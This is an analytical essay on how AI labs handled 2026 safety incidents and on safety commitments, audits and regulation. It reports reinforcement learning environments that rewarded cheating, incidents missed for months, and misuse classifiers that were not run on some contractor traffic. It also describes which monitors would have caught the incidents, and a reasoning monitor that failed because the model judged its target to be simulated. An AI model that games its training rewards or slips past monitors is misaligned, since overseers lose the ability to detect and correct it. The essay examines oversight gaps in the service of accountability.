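Anthropic also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month that April. Teams were producing environments faster than reviewers could check them, and some rewarded cheating. During the freeze, staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use, and the teams that owned them had to fix them and have them recertified. But reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false positive, and the flawed environment stayed in training. Google's engineers had lost patience with FindBugs in a similar way, although Anthropic's reviewers had been ordered to do the checks.

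The spring work overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments. The Office of Representative Casar, an American congressman, criticised Anthropic in a letter for taking about three months to detect the earliest incident it had disclosed. The company began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic later found another incident, from January 2026, which it had missed for about seven months.

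Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which policy required, had a similar gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months after Anthropic deployed the classifiers in May 2025, it didn't run them on some of its contractors' conversations. Senior managers can require a safeguard everywhere, but someone still has to find every route by which people reach the model.

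### How much was already in place

OpenAI and Anthropic responded within weeks, perhaps because they already had relevant tools and people. OpenAI was extending a monitoring system that already covered some of its training. Since Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model, Anthropic had been building tools to detect bad behaviour during reinforcement learning, and it had just spent months strengthening its security.

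Anthropic later tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents it disclosed. The cybersecurity classifiers that it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers for autonomous actions in its coding tool would have blocked two. Testers had deliberately run the models without such safeguards to measure their full abilities. Anthropic therefore already had some of the technology it needed in its products, but was not using it where the incidents happened. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated.

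OpenAI had the wider monitoring running within weeks, but many projects had to wait for safer environments, and the company didn't report on the rebuilt environments until October. This fits the argument for small additions, since engineers can extend a monitor faster than they can rebuild the clusters where models train. But neither company says how much of its August software was new, or how many of the people who built it already worked on safety or security. A company without monitors or safety engineers would probably have taken much longer, but public evidence doesn't establish that.

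### Whether commitments are worth making

Shah told 80,000 Hours that he opposes firm safety commitments, meaning public promises to keep doing something whatever happens. He thinks they risk binding a company to a bad idea, but his main objection is that they don't work, because a company that wants to escape one will find a way. He argued that rules written in advance contain little intelligence, so people under pressure will get around a loose rule, while a very strict one will burden companies more than they will accept.

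For this reason, Shah trusts Google's statements more than those of Anthropic or OpenAI. He thinks Google's first Frontier Safety Framework described more accurately what the company would do, though critics called it weak because it never used the word "commit".

Wiblin answered that promises have other purposes. A company can use them to protect itself against future temptation and to tell competitors what to expect. They also give outsiders something specific to campaign for, since nobody can check a promise to do whatever turns out to be right.

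Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, about two months after Shah's interview, and mostly dropped the term "commitment", for reasons that Wiblin considered related to Shah's. More importantly, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company now publishes goals instead, which its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* presents partly as a way to coordinate work across many departments.

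The revision supports Shah's prediction that companies will abandon commitments they no longer want. Anthropic then froze its training environments in April and paused some of them again that summer, which suggests that a company may pause without a pledge. But those pauses were short and affected only part of its work, and Anthropic chose their terms. The pledge it gave up would have required it to stop while a competitor continued, which would have harmed the company much more.

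Shah also overlooks the effect a revocable promise can have while it lasts. Anthropic could have rewritten its scaling policy at any time, but while in force it helped get the misuse classifiers deployed. OpenAI's 20% pledge had no comparable effect because it set no test that a particular launch or budget could fail.

### Rules that companies can't leave

If companies can abandon their own promises, the natural remedy is a rule that someone else enforces, which can also make acting alone less of a disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI said its pauses hurt it competitively. OpenAI wants developers to agree on thresholds that none will cross without showing that their safeguards are adequate, but it did not define the first threshold. Anthropic also supports coordinated limits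 on the pace of development, provided that they are lawful and outsiders can verify them. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

Shah's other objection, that good practice changes, applies to laws too, and legislatures usually correct mistakes more slowly than companies do. If a law had required developers to add alignment papers to their training data, it would now require something many researchers think harmful. Wiblin compared the outside evaluators Shah favours to central banks, whose staff are in constant contact with the banks they supervise. Shah said this was almost exactly the model he wanted, though he doubted it was politically possible. He would be cautious even about promising auditors access, because some tests involve information about weapons that an outside organisation might not be able to protect.

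Anthropic has agreed to something similar for its 2026 incidents. For an initial eight weeks, METR's investigators can examine a wide range of records and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with them. But Anthropic signed this contract voluntarily and could decline to sign one after the next incident.

An audit law removes that choice. Illinois adopted an audit requirement for AI developers in July 2026. Such a requirement can remain useful as methods change because it doesn't have to specify which safety techniques a company uses. It can also help a company's safety staff. An engineer who wants a product team to maintain a monitor can say that an auditor will ask for its records, and the two don't need to agree about catastrophic risk.

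The Illinois requirement is too recent to show whether this works, but companies have already changed their documents in response to other laws. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy.

Documents are the easiest thing for a company to produce and for an auditor to check. An auditor who read only Anthropic's policy in 2025 would have learned that classifiers protected its models against misuse for biological weapons, but not that the classifiers weren't running on some contractors' conversations. Discovering that would have required access to the company's systems and enough time to compare the traffic with the classifiers' records.
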